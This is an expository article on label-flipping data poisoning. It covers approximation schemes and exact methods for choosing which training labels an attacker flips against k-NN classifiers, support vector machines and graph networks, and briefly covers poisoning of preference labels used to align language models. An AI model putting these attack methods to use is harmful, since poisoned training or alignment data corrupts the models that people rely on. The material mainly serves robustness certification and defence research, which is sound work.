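# Approximation schemes for label-flipping attacks: giving up a little corruption for polynomial running time

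## Label flipping as an optimisation problem

A label-flipping attack damages a machine-learning system by corrupting the labels in its training data. A classifier learns to sort items into classes from a list of training points, each with features (the word counts of an email, the pixels of a scanned digit) and a label that gives its class (spam or not spam, 1 or 7). Many labels come from people, and if those people are crowd workers or anonymous users, some may give wrong labels on purpose. The tampering is hard to spot because the features don't change.

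Choosing which labels to flip, when an attacker can change only a few, is an optimisation problem that is hard for many classifiers. Approximation schemes run in polynomial time by accepting an attack that may do slightly less damage than the best one, within a margin fixed in advance.

### Flips, budget and corruption

A *label flip* changes the label of one training point and leaves its features alone. Most of the theory deals with two classes, so a flip replaces the label with the other one. The *budget*, m, is the largest number of labels the attacker may flip. A set of at most m training points with flipped labels is an *m-poison*. The term comes from *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* by Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023 and deals with attacks on the *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) classifier.

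k-NN is about the simplest classifier there is. To label a point, it finds the k training points closest to it and takes their majority label; with two classes and an odd k there are no ties. The data consist of n points with d features each, so d is the dimension of the space in which "closest" has its meaning.

The *corruption* of a poison is the number of evaluated points whose predicted label after the flips differs from their original label. The largest corruption that any m-poison achieves is *OPT*, or OPT(m) when the budget needs to be explicit. Because predictions are compared with original labels, a point whose own label was flipped counts as corrupted if the vote produces the flipped label, and a point that k-NN misclassified before the attack already counts before any flips. The evaluated points can be the training points or a separate test set whose neighbours come from the training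 data; Ihara Centurion and colleagues treat both cases.

The following example, which is not from a published paper, illustrates this with nine points on a line. They lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 22, and all have the same label; k is 3, and each point counts as one of its own neighbours. The points at 0, 1 and 2 are then one another's nearest neighbours, and the same holds in the other two triples, so the predictions in each triple depend only on its own labels. One flip in a triple leaves a majority of two to one for the old label, and no prediction changes. Two flips reverse the majority, and all three points get the wrong label, including the one whose own label was not flipped. Four flips, two in each of two triples, corrupt six points. As the budget grows from 0 to 6, OPT takes the values 0, 0, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 9. If points did not count as their own neighbours, the point at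 0 would take its third vote from the point at 10.

### Most corruption or fewest flips

The problem comes in two forms. In the budget form, the attacker has m flips and wants to cause as much corruption as possible. In the other form, the attacker wants to reach a fixed corruption goal with as few flips as possible. The smallest number of flips that reaches the goal is the *robustness*, r. If the goal is to corrupt six of the nine points above, r is 4.

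Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study the fewest-flips form for a single target, such as a loan application that the applicant wants a model to approve. In a data set of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a classifier could mistake for a 4 after two of the thousands of training labels were changed. Researchers who work on certificates, which are proofs that a prediction survives tampering, look instead for the largest number of flips that cannot change a prediction, as Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) do in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. This number is r − 1, where r is the fewest flips that can change the prediction.

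An exact method for one form yields an exact method for the other. OPT never falls as the budget grows, because an m-poison may leave part of its budget unused. The robustness for the goal "at least t corrupted points" is therefore the smallest m with OPT(m) ≥ t, and a binary search finds it after about log₂ n runs of a solver for the budget form. Similarly, a binary search over t solves the budget form using a solver for robustness. A good approximation for one form need not give a good approximation for the other. In the nine-point example, using three flips instead of four halves the corruption.

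The attacker is also restricted by having to use a single set of flipped labels against all the evaluated points. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) computed the worst case with and without this restriction for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. Their worst case with the restriction is OPT, except that it counts changed predictions rather than wrong ones. On one citation graph, an attacker who could flip up to a fifth of the training labels could change any prediction by targeting it alone. But any single set of flips provably left more than 40 per cent of the test predictions unchanged for every graph network compared.

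Both forms also appear in recent work on language models, where the labels record which of two answers a person preferred. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) minimises the number of flipped labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives a lower bound on that number. Each flip can shift the gradient, the vector along which training adjusts the model, only by a limited amount. An attacker who has to cancel a gradient of length L exactly therefore needs at least L/(2β) flips, where β is a parameter of the training method that scales the effect of each label. The bound does not show that this many flips are enough.

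### Learners that react to the flips

k-NN needs no training. The labels themselves are the model, and one finds the corruption of a given poison by counting votes. Most other classifiers have weights, and training sets those weights so as to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier fits the labels. The attacker then has to reckon with a learner that adapts to whatever labels it receives, and the optimisation problem has two levels. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 if not. The attacker's problem is to

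maximise, over z, the sum of loss(w(z); xⱼ, yⱼ) over the evaluated points j, subject to z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ m,

where w(z) is the learner's answer, the weights that

minimise, over w, the sum of loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ)) over the training points i.

The factor 1 − 2zᵢ reverses the sign of a flipped label. The term w(z) is awkward because evaluating a single candidate poison takes a full training run.

In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used a heuristic to choose which labels to flip in an attack on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, put the problem into the two-level form, with a cost for flipping each label and a cap C on the total cost. (If every flip costs 1, C is the budget m.) They tried to find the true optimum for 20 flips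 among 300 training points by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

The working attack solves the problem only approximately. It looks for a relabelling that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. Each flip variable can take any value between 0 and 1, and the attack alternates between two easy problems, training the classifier with the fractional flips held fixed and choosing the fractional flips with the classifier held fixed. This usually converges within five to ten rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 points. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest values until the budget runs out.

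On many of ten real data sets, the attack flipped 20 of 200 training labels and raised the error of a support vector machine with a curved boundary to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues had no way of knowing how close this came to the most damage 20 flips could do. The attack is certainly not always optimal. With straight boundaries, simply flipping the points furthest from the boundary sometimes took fewer flips to reach 50 per cent error. On one data set with 300 training points, that method needed to flip 21.4 per cent of the labels, while the optimised attack needed 25.2 per cent.

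Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a greedy attack that chooses flips one at a time. At each step it tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier for every trial, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a validation set, until it has used the budget. For 20 flips among 100 training points, this takes 1,810 training runs, where a full search would need about 5 × 10²⁰. Xiao and colleagues had warned against greedy rules based only on the current classifier, since any flip may change it. Retraining addresses that objection but takes more computation, and the search still looks only one flip ahead. On breast-cancer, handwritten-digit and spam data, flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization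 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on preference data that still selects flips one at a time, adding in each of up to K steps the flip best aligned with the part of the attacker's intended change that remains after the earlier flips.

### Why greedy selection has no guarantee here

For some selection problems, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best value. The guarantee holds if the value never falls when the set grows and has diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) starts from this classical result.

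Corruption under k-NN violates the condition, and the nine points provide a counterexample. Flipping the label of the point at 1 adds no corrupted points by itself, but adds three if the label of the point at 0 has already been flipped. No single flip increases corruption, so a greedy attack that stops when no flip offers a gain will not flip any labels.

An attack does better if it spends its whole budget even when no flip gives an immediate gain, breaking ties arbitrarily. With two flips it succeeds, because after an arbitrary first flip, a second flip in the same triple gains three. With four flips it can fail. Once the first triple has turned, every remaining flip again gains nothing by itself. The third flip may be wasted on the last point of that triple, and the fourth cannot turn a new triple alone, so the attack corrupts three points where six were possible. A larger k makes this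 worse. Suppose there are two distant groups of five points, all with the same label, and k is 5, so that turning a group takes three flips. With a budget of three, the first two flips can land in different groups. The third then completes neither, and the attack corrupts no points where the best attack corrupts five.

Bian and colleagues also give a guarantee for functions that fall short of diminishing returns by a measurable amount. Their measure is the submodularity ratio γ, the largest number for which the separate gains of any set of items add up to at least γ times their joint gain. Full diminishing returns mean γ = 1. The flips at 0 and 1 gain nothing separately but three together, so here γ = 0 and the guaranteed fraction is also zero. The greedy method may still work, but the attacker has no guarantee that it will.

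With mixed labels, the other condition also fails. Suppose the labels in a triple are A, B and B. Flipping one B produces a majority for A and corrupts both points that were originally B. If the attacker also flips the original A, the majority returns to B and only one point is wrong, so the extra flip halves the damage.

Greedy search has more information to use when the target is a trained classifier, because a flip can raise the classifier's loss without changing any prediction. But the loss is only a substitute for the attacker's objective. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, object that both attacker and learner care about errors on test data, and that raising a bound on the error does not necessarily raise the error itself. They also face too many possible label sets to search them all, so their defence trains a support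 vector machine against a simulated attacker, who in each round flips a few labels drawn at random from among the most influential training points. This method is fast but, like greedy search, it is a heuristic.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Trying every subset of n labels takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10¹⁸ for 60 points and doubles with each further point. With a small fixed budget of m flips, exhaustive search is polynomial because there are at most about nᵐ sets to try. For example, the 44,850 pairs among 300 points can be checked quickly. But the exponent grows with the budget, and the search that Xiao and colleagues abandoned had a budget of only 20.

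*Vertex cover* is a standard example of a problem for which nobody expects a polynomial-time method. A graph consists of vertices, some of them joined by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The smallest cover of a triangle has two vertices, because any single vertex misses the opposite edge. In a star, the centre alone covers every edge. Finding the smallest cover of a large, irregular graph is hard, but checking that a proposed set is a cover only requires going through the edges one by one.

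The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. For example, deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover with fewer than a given number of vertices is NP-complete.

Hardness proofs use a *reduction*, a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, a vertex cover touches every edge, so no edge can join two vertices left out of it. A graph with n vertices therefore has a cover of s vertices exactly when it has n − s vertices with no edge between any two of them. Anyone who could quickly find the largest set of mutually unconnected vertices could quickly find the smallest cover, so finding the largest unconnected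 set is NP-hard too. To show that a label-flipping problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it, rather than the other way round. Gupta and colleagues do this with vertex cover for linear classifiers.

Some hardness claims in the literature have weaker support than this. Xiao and colleagues justify their relaxed attack by pointing out that two-level problems are NP-hard even in their simplest linear form, but a particular problem in a hard class can still be easy. Sabanayagam and colleagues solved the label-flip problem for very wide neural networks by translating it into mixed-integer programming, which is NP-hard in general; Mohgaonkar and colleagues later found conditions under which the same problem takes only polynomial time. Even a hardness proof applies only to finding the exact optimum on the worst inputs. A given data set may still be easy, as the nine points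 are, or an answer close to the optimum may be easy to find.

### What near-optimal attacks are for

Strong attacks are as useful to defenders as they are to attackers. Paudice and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. They concede that this is unrealistic but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. However, a heuristic attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If it corrupts 50 points, the worst case is at least 50, and a learner may look safe merely because the attack was weak.

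This matters most when comparing classifiers, which is the use Ihara Centurion and colleagues intend. Suppose an attack corrupts 50 points against one classifier and 80 against another. The first is more robust only if no other poison of the same size could corrupt 80 points there too. Each classifier also needs its own attack, since the best poison against k-NN may not be the best against a support vector machine.

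Exact solutions allow sound comparisons of how well different networks resist label flipping. On synthetic graphs with 20 training labels, two of which the attacker could flip, Sabanayagam and colleagues proved that on average 67 per cent of a standard graph network's predictions would survive. The figure was about 89 per cent for a simplified network without the non-linear step, and about 51 per cent for a network that ignores the links. The ranking depends on the data. On one citation graph, with the same share of labels open to flipping, the standard and simplified networks had almost the same figure.

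But outside special cases, exact solutions have so far been limited to small data sets. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit of that method at a few hundred training points, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) shows an optimal attack of five label flips on a toy data set. On larger data, an attack with a proven margin of error can still show which of two classifiers is more robust if the margin is narrow enough. If an attack on one classifier corrupts 50 points and a proof shows that no attack can corrupt more than 60, a second classifier on which an attack corrupts 80 is less robust.

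## What epsilon measures

The user of an approximation scheme chooses a number ε between 0 and 1, and the scheme returns an m-poison whose corruption is proven to fall short of OPT by at most a margin set by ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger attack but takes longer to compute. The margin is a fraction ε of some quantity, so its size also depends on that quantity.

### Additive and multiplicative guarantees

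An *additive guarantee* bounds the loss as a fraction of the number of points, n, so the corruption is at least OPT − εn. A *multiplicative guarantee* bounds the loss as a fraction of the optimum, so the corruption is at least (1 − ε)·OPT. The k-NN scheme of Ihara Centurion and colleagues has an additive guarantee. When the attacker targets a separate test set, n is the number of test points.

The additive and multiplicative guarantees can differ greatly. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, an additive guarantee allows a loss of 50 points whatever the optimum is. If OPT is 120, the attack corrupts at least 70 points under the additive guarantee and at least 114 under the multiplicative one. If OPT is 30, the additive lower bound is −20, which an attacker can meet without flipping any labels. The multiplicative lower bound is 28.5, so the attack corrupts at least 29 points, since the count must be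 a whole number.

With either guarantee, a defender can use the attack the scheme finds to calculate an upper limit on how many points any m-poison can corrupt. If that attack corrupts 114 points and the multiplicative ε is 0.05, no m-poison corrupts more than 114/0.95 = 120. If the same ε is additive and there are 1,000 points, the limit is 114 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 164.

A multiplicative guarantee is never weaker than an additive one with the same ε, because OPT is at most n. Getting a multiplicative guarantee from an additive one requires a lower bound on OPT. If OPT is at least n/10, an additive scheme run with ε/10 loses at most εn/10, which is at most ε·OPT. To match the 114 points above, an additive scheme would need ε = 0.006, and the extra accuracy would increase the attacker's running time.

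Lecture notes from Duke University use this conversion for the knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited size with items of the greatest total value. The algorithm loses at most εV, where V is the value of the most valuable item. Packing that item alone is allowed, so V is at most OPT and the loss is at most ε·OPT. Label flipping has no such obvious lower bound on OPT. In the nine-point example, OPT is zero for a budget of one flip.

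A multiplicative guarantee can be weak when the classifier already makes mistakes, because corruption includes points that were misclassified before the attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 points start out misclassified and the best attack raises this to 120. With ε = 0.2, the guarantee is 96 corrupted points, fewer than the 100 the attacker gets by doing nothing. With ε = 0.05, it is 114, so the attack may miss up to 6 of the 20 additional errors.

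A stricter guarantee would limit the loss to c points, where c stays fixed however large the data set becomes. Motwani, in *Lecture Notes on Approximation Algorithms*, calls this an absolute guarantee and finds it mainly in problems whose optimum is easy to narrow to a small range. For example, if the vertex with the most edges in a graph has Δ of them, colouring the edges so that no two edges of the same colour meet takes either Δ or Δ + 1 colours. Always using Δ + 1 therefore uses at most one colour too many, even though finding the exact number is NP-hard. For knapsack, by contrast, Motwani proves that limiting the loss to a constant is as hard as finding the optimum. Multiplying every item's value by c + 1 makes any nonzero loss at least c + 1, so an algorithm that loses at most c must find the optimum.

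A similar argument, not taken from a published paper, works for label flips with a separate test set. Repeating every test point c + 1 times, with the training data unchanged, multiplies each poison's corruption by c + 1. An algorithm that loses at most c points on the enlarged test set therefore loses at most c/(c + 1) of a point on the original, which is less than one point and so must be zero. Finding an attack with constant loss is thus no easier than finding an exact one. The argument does not rule out a loss of εn, because repeating the test points also multiplies the permitted loss.

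### Slack in the budget or the target

The attacker can also relax the limit on flips instead of the corruption. The algorithm may then flip (1 + ε)m labels, but its corruption must be at least the best that m flips can achieve. Shachnai and Tamir (2005), in *Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes*, describe this as resource augmentation. In packing problems, for instance, an algorithm may use bins slightly larger than specified.

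In the nine-point example, having one flip fewer halved the corruption, but the loss can be far greater. The following example, which is not from a published paper, has two distant groups of 101 points. Each point counts as its own neighbour and k = 101, so each point's neighbours are its whole group. In group A, 100 points have label P and one has label Q. In group B, all 101 points have label P. Fifty flips in A produce a majority of 51 to 50 for Q and corrupt 100 points, the most possible with 50 flips. An algorithm allowed 2 per cent more flips may instead make 51 flips in B, which corrupts all 101 points there, in addition to the one in A that was already wrong. This is more corruption than the guarantee requires. But if the attacker has only 50 flips and undoes any one of the 51, group B returns to its original majority and the corruption falls from 102 to 1.

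Slack in the budget is acceptable to a defender estimating the robustness r, but not to an attacker with a hard limit. For the defender, 51 flips instead of 50 makes little difference.

Some attacks aim for something other than a number of wrong predictions. For example, an attacker who tampers with preference data to shift a model's gradient by a chosen vector can accept a total shift within a small distance of that vector. The tolerance is then a distance rather than a share of the corruption.

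### PTAS, EPTAS and FPTAS

The standard names for approximation schemes describe how their running time grows. Schuurman and Woeginger, in *Approximation Schemes*, define a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) as a family of algorithms, one for each ε, that come within a factor 1 − ε of the maximum and run in time polynomial in the input size, with an exponent that may depend on ε. A *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme* (FPTAS) runs in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

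The *efficient polynomial-time approximation scheme* (EPTAS) lies between these, since every FPTAS is an EPTAS and every EPTAS is a PTAS. *Structure of Polynomial-Time Approximation* (van Leeuwen and van Leeuwen, 2009) uses a definition in which the running time is f(1/ε) times a fixed polynomial in the input size n. The function f may grow very fast, but ε does not affect the exponent of n.

These definitions are for multiplicative guarantees, but the same three forms of running time also apply to additive ones. The k-NN scheme has an additive guarantee and, when the dimension and k are fixed, the running time of an EPTAS.

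The following table gives the number of steps for a typical running time of each kind, with n = 1,000.

| ε | n^(1/ε), a PTAS | n·2^(1/ε), an EPTAS | n/ε, an FPTAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 1,024,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10³⁰⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³³ | 100,000 |

At a billion steps per second, the PTAS with ε = 0.1 would take about 30 trillion years and the EPTAS about a millisecond. Doubling the data would multiply the PTAS's running time by 1,024 but only double the EPTAS's. At ε = 0.01, however, the EPTAS would also take too long to run.

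A scheme can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use. One early example, which Graham published in 1969, is for dividing jobs among identical machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. It finds the best schedule for the longest jobs by trying every possibility, then gives each remaining job, longest first, to the machine with the least work. In the version that Shachnai and Tamir present, ten machines and ε = 0.1 require an exact schedule for the 90 longest jobs, and there are 10⁹⁰ ways to assign 90 jobs to ten machines. This number is constant for a fixed number of machines and a fixed ε, so the scheme is still a PTAS. Shachnai and Tamir accept that some schemes are too slow to use, but value them for helping to identify which problems have a PTAS.

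An EPTAS is more useful on large inputs than its definition suggests. Van Leeuwen and van Leeuwen prove that a problem has an EPTAS exactly when it has a scheme that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε but guarantees accuracy ε only on inputs above a certain size, which depends on ε. An EPTAS that takes f(1/ε)·p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial, can be turned into such a scheme by stopping it after n·p(n) steps and returning a cruder solution if it hasn't finished. It finishes whenever n is at least f(1/ε). With f(1/ε) = 2^(1/ε), an accuracy of 10 per cent is guaranteed from n = 1,024 and one of 5 per cent from about a million. For a faster-growing f, the required n may exceed the size of any real data set.

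### Corruption is a whole number

An attacker would most like to have an FPTAS, but almost certainly none exists if the exact attack is NP-hard. Corruption is a whole number between 0 and n, so an FPTAS run with epsilon below 1/n would lose less than 1 and therefore find an optimal attack in polynomial time.

Suppose that an additive scheme ran in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. Run it with ε = 1/(2n). Its guarantee is then

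corruption ≥ OPT − εn = OPT − 1/2.

Both the corruption and OPT are whole numbers, and the corruption cannot exceed OPT, so the two are equal. The running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε, so with 1/ε equal to 2n it is polynomial in n alone. The scheme would therefore find an optimal poison in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP if that problem is NP-hard.

Schuurman and Woeginger give a published version of this argument for multiplicative schemes. If a problem is NP-hard, all its solutions have whole-number values, and the optimum is at most a polynomial in the input size, then the problem has no FPTAS unless P = NP. Corruption meets both conditions on the values. The additive version above, which replaces the loss ε·OPT with εn, is a small extension that does not come from a published paper.

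With 1,000 points, the argument requires ε = 1/2,000. An FPTAS that took n/ε steps would find the exact optimum in two million steps, even though there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of labels. An EPTAS that took n·2^(1/ε) steps would need about 10⁶⁰⁵, far more than trying every set. The existence of such an EPTAS is therefore consistent with the belief that P and NP differ.

So for an NP-hard attack, the running time of any scheme that is polynomial in n for each fixed ε must grow faster than every polynomial in n and 1/ε together. In an EPTAS, f must therefore outgrow every polynomial in 1/ε. The argument allows f to grow more slowly than an exponential, for example as (1/ε)^log(1/ε), and it doesn't limit what a scheme can do at a single fixed ε such as 0.05.

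The argument does not apply to knapsack because its values can be very large. Motwani describes an exact algorithm for knapsack whose running time grows with the size of the values, and turns it into an FPTAS by dividing every value by a number K and rounding down. Each item loses less than K in value, so n items together lose less than nK, and choosing K in proportion to the largest value keeps this loss small. A corruption count has no large values to round, since each point counts as exactly 1.

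Only the quantity being maximised has to be a small whole number. The flip costs can be arbitrarily large and can differ between labels, as in the formulation of Xiao and colleagues. Schuurman and Woeginger give an example with this structure, in which the goal is to pack as many items as possible into a knapsack that limits both weight and volume. The weights and volumes may be huge, but the objective only counts items, and the problem has no FPTAS unless P = NP. If an attacker maximises a classifier's loss instead of its errors, even a very close approximation can fall slightly short of the optimum, because a loss can take fractional values.

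### Schemes that use randomness

The k-NN scheme is randomized and guarantees an expected corruption of at least OPT − εn, but a single run can do worse. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, the expected loss relative to OPT is at most 50. The loss is never negative, so it can reach 100 or more in at most half of all runs, as otherwise the average would exceed 50. If an attacker runs the scheme ten times and keeps the best poison, the chance of losing 100 points or more is at most 1 in 1,024.

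The whole-number argument also works for randomised schemes, in a slightly weaker form. This version, too, is a derivation that does not come from a published paper. With ε = 1/(2n), the expected loss is at most 1/2. Every run that misses the optimum loses at least one point, so the probability of missing it is at most the expected loss:

Pr(loss ≥ 1) ≤ E(loss) ≤ 1/2.

At least half of all runs therefore return an optimal poison. The attacker cannot tell whether a single run did so, but can repeat the scheme and keep the poison with the highest corruption. After 20 independent runs, the chance that none found an optimal poison is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Comparing the poisons is quick for k-NN, but a classifier with weights has to be trained once for each poison.

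If such a scheme ran in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, it would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. To decide whether some m-poison corrupts at least t points, one could run the scheme 20 times and answer yes if any result reached t. A yes would always be correct, and the chance of a wrong no would be at most one in a million. Randomised algorithms of this kind could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This would not prove P = NP, but most complexity theorists consider it about as unlikely.

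### Cut, solve and combine

Many approximation schemes cut the instance into small pieces, solve each piece exactly, combine the solutions and bound the loss caused by the cuts. Schuurman and Woeginger describe a more general pattern, in which one simplifies the instance, solves the simplified version exactly and translates the solution back. They warn against simplifying too little, which leaves the problem as hard as before, and against simplifying so much that the solution has no bearing on the original.

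One example of the recipe in Shachnai and Tamir is covering points in the plane with as few discs of diameter D as possible. The algorithm divides the plane into vertical strips of width D and groups the strips ℓ at a time, which leaves a cut every ℓD. It covers the points in each group separately, then combines the discs from all the groups. A disc of the optimal solution that crosses a cut may have to be replaced by two, one for each side.

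There are ℓ ways to group the strips, each shifted from the last by D, and no two of them share a cut. Each optimal disc crosses a cut in at most one grouping, so the cuts add at most OPT discs over all ℓ groupings, and at least one grouping adds no more than OPT/ℓ. The algorithm tries every grouping and keeps the best result. Cutting the wide strips crosswise in the same way produces squares of side ℓD. A square of fixed size needs only a limited number of discs, so exhaustive search can solve it. After both rounds of cuts, the algorithm uses at most (1 + 1/ℓ)² times the optimal number of discs. Setting ℓ = 41 keeps the excess to at most 5 per cent. A smaller ε requires a larger ℓ, and the larger squares take longer to solve.

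A scheme can choose its cuts at random instead of trying every shift. Arora's scheme for the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of points) places a grid over the plane at random and searches only the tours that cross the grid lines at specified points. The best such tour is, on average over grid positions, only slightly longer than the best tour overall.

For label flips, cutting the data makes exhaustive search feasible. Fifty pieces of 20 points each have about 52 million sets of labels to check, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for all 1,000 points together. Combining the results is harder than in the disc problem, because the pieces share one budget of flips, which the attacker has to divide among them. The cuts also separate some points from their neighbours. Within a piece, one can predict the vote only for a point that has all k of its nearest neighbours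 there. The other points are *boundary points*, and a flip in another piece may change their predictions.

Ignoring the boundary points loses little if there are few of them. Whether the guarantee is additive or multiplicative depends on how one counts the loss. In the disc problem, the cuts add discs only where they cross discs of the optimal solution, so the loss is a fraction of OPT and the guarantee is multiplicative. Ihara Centurion and colleagues count every boundary point as a possible loss, whether or not the best poison would have corrupted it. Their random cuts create at most εn boundary points on average, so the guarantee they state is additive.

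## Attacks whose best flips can be found exactly

For some label-flipping attacks, the attacker can find the best flips exactly by sorting a list or filling in a small table, so no approximation scheme is needed. The simplest targets a single prediction of k-NN.

### One test point under k-NN

Suppose k is 5 and the neighbours of a test point vote 4 to 1 for label A over label B. Flipping a label outside the five has no effect, and flipping the one B only increases A's lead. A useful flip changes an A to a B, which reduces the lead by two. The vote is 3 to 2 after one such flip and 2 to 3 after two, so the robustness r is 2.

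In general, if A leads by s_A votes to s_B, then j flips change the prediction when

s_A − j < s_B + j, that is, when j > (s_A − s_B)/2.

With two labels and an odd k, the lead s_A − s_B is odd, so r = (s_A − s_B + 1)/2. The attacker can flip any r of A's voters.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove a matching certificate. The prediction stays at A as long as the attacker tampers with at most ⌈(s_A − s_B + t)/2⌉ − 1 training points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and t is 1 if A wins ties and 0 otherwise. For a vote of 4 to 1 the formula gives 1 either way, which is r − 1. The certificate also covers attackers who insert or delete points, since each tampered point moves at most one vote from A to B. It may be too cautious against those attackers, but it is exact for label flips because the attacker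 can always flip two of A's four voters.

A larger k allows larger leads. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 for two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), so a unanimous vote withstands about 2,500 flips. With a smaller k, the classifier made fewer mistakes on clean data, but its guarantees stopped holding at a smaller number of poisoned points.

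### Many test points with one neighbour

When k is 1, each test point gets the label of its nearest training point. A simple count then gives the best attack on any number of test points. This derivation does not come from a published paper.

Among the test points whose nearest neighbour is training point i, the classifier gets gᵢ right and bᵢ wrong. With two labels, flipping i makes the gᵢ correct predictions wrong and the bᵢ wrong ones correct, so corruption changes by gᵢ − bᵢ. Each test point depends on only one training point, so the changes from different flips add up. The attacker sorts the training points by gᵢ − bᵢ, largest first, and flips the first m, stopping early if the scores are no longer positive.

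| Training point | Right (g) | Wrong (b) | Score (g − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In this example, 9 of 28 test points are misclassified before the attack. Three flips raise the number to 20, and a larger budget does not raise it further. Once the nearest neighbours are known, sorting n training points takes O(n log n) steps. The scheme of Ihara Centurion and colleagues also covers k = 1, but it would only approximate the best flips, which sorting finds exactly.

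If the evaluated points are the training points, no two points coincide, and each point counts as its own neighbour, then every score is 1. Any m flips then corrupt exactly m points, so every choice of m flips is optimal.

### Kernel machines and very wide networks

A support vector machine can use a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two points are. To classify a test point t, it multiplies each training label (+1 or −1) by a weight αᵢ and by the similarity Qₜᵢ between t and training point i, then adds up the results. The prediction is the sign of the sum. Each weight can be at most a constant C. Training normally chooses the weights based on the labels, which makes the attacker's problem a two-level one.

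Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a small enough C removes this response. If, for every training point i, C times the sum of |Qᵢⱼ| over all training points j is at most 1, then every weight equals C whatever the labels are. For example, with 1,000 training points and no similarity exceeding 1 in size, C = 0.001 is small enough.

The proof looks at the function that training minimises, which for a machine without a constant (bias) term in its score is

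−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ Qᵢⱼ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C.

Its slope in αᵢ is −1 + Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ. Since labels are ±1 and weights are at most C, the second term is at most C Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ|, which the condition limits to 1. The slope is therefore never positive, so raising a weight never makes the fit worse, and training can set every weight to C. This holds for any choice of labels.

With equal weights, the prediction is the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Qₜᵢ. Let aᵢ be the contribution of training point i, counted as positive if it supports the current prediction, and let S be the sum of all contributions. Flipping label i turns aᵢ into −aᵢ and lowers the sum by 2aᵢ. A set of flips changes the prediction when the contributions of the flipped points add up to more than S/2.

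The attacker therefore sorts the contributions and flips labels in order from the largest contribution down until the flipped contributions total more than S/2. If this takes q flips, the q − 1 largest contributions add up to at most S/2. No other set of q − 1 or fewer contributions has a larger total, so no smaller attack works. Sorting takes O(n log n) steps and the additions take O(n).

If five contributions are 6, 5, 4, 2 and −1, their sum is 16, so the flipped ones must total more than 8. The largest is 6 and the two largest total 11, so r is 2. Flipping those two takes the score from 16 to 4 and then to −6. Four training points support the prediction and one opposes it, as in the 4-to-1 vote, but unequal contributions can change r. If the largest were 14, the sum would be 24 and one flip would be enough.

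Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that such a machine is a nearest-neighbour classifier with weighted votes. The k-NN margin is the special case in which the k nearest points have weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

With more than two classes, the attacker computes how many flips each rival class needs to overtake the current winner and takes the smallest number. This minimum is correct even if a third class ends up ahead of both, because the prediction has still changed. For K classes, this takes O(Kn log n) steps. Forcing the prediction to a particular class is a different problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as NP-hard and give only upper and lower bounds on the solution.

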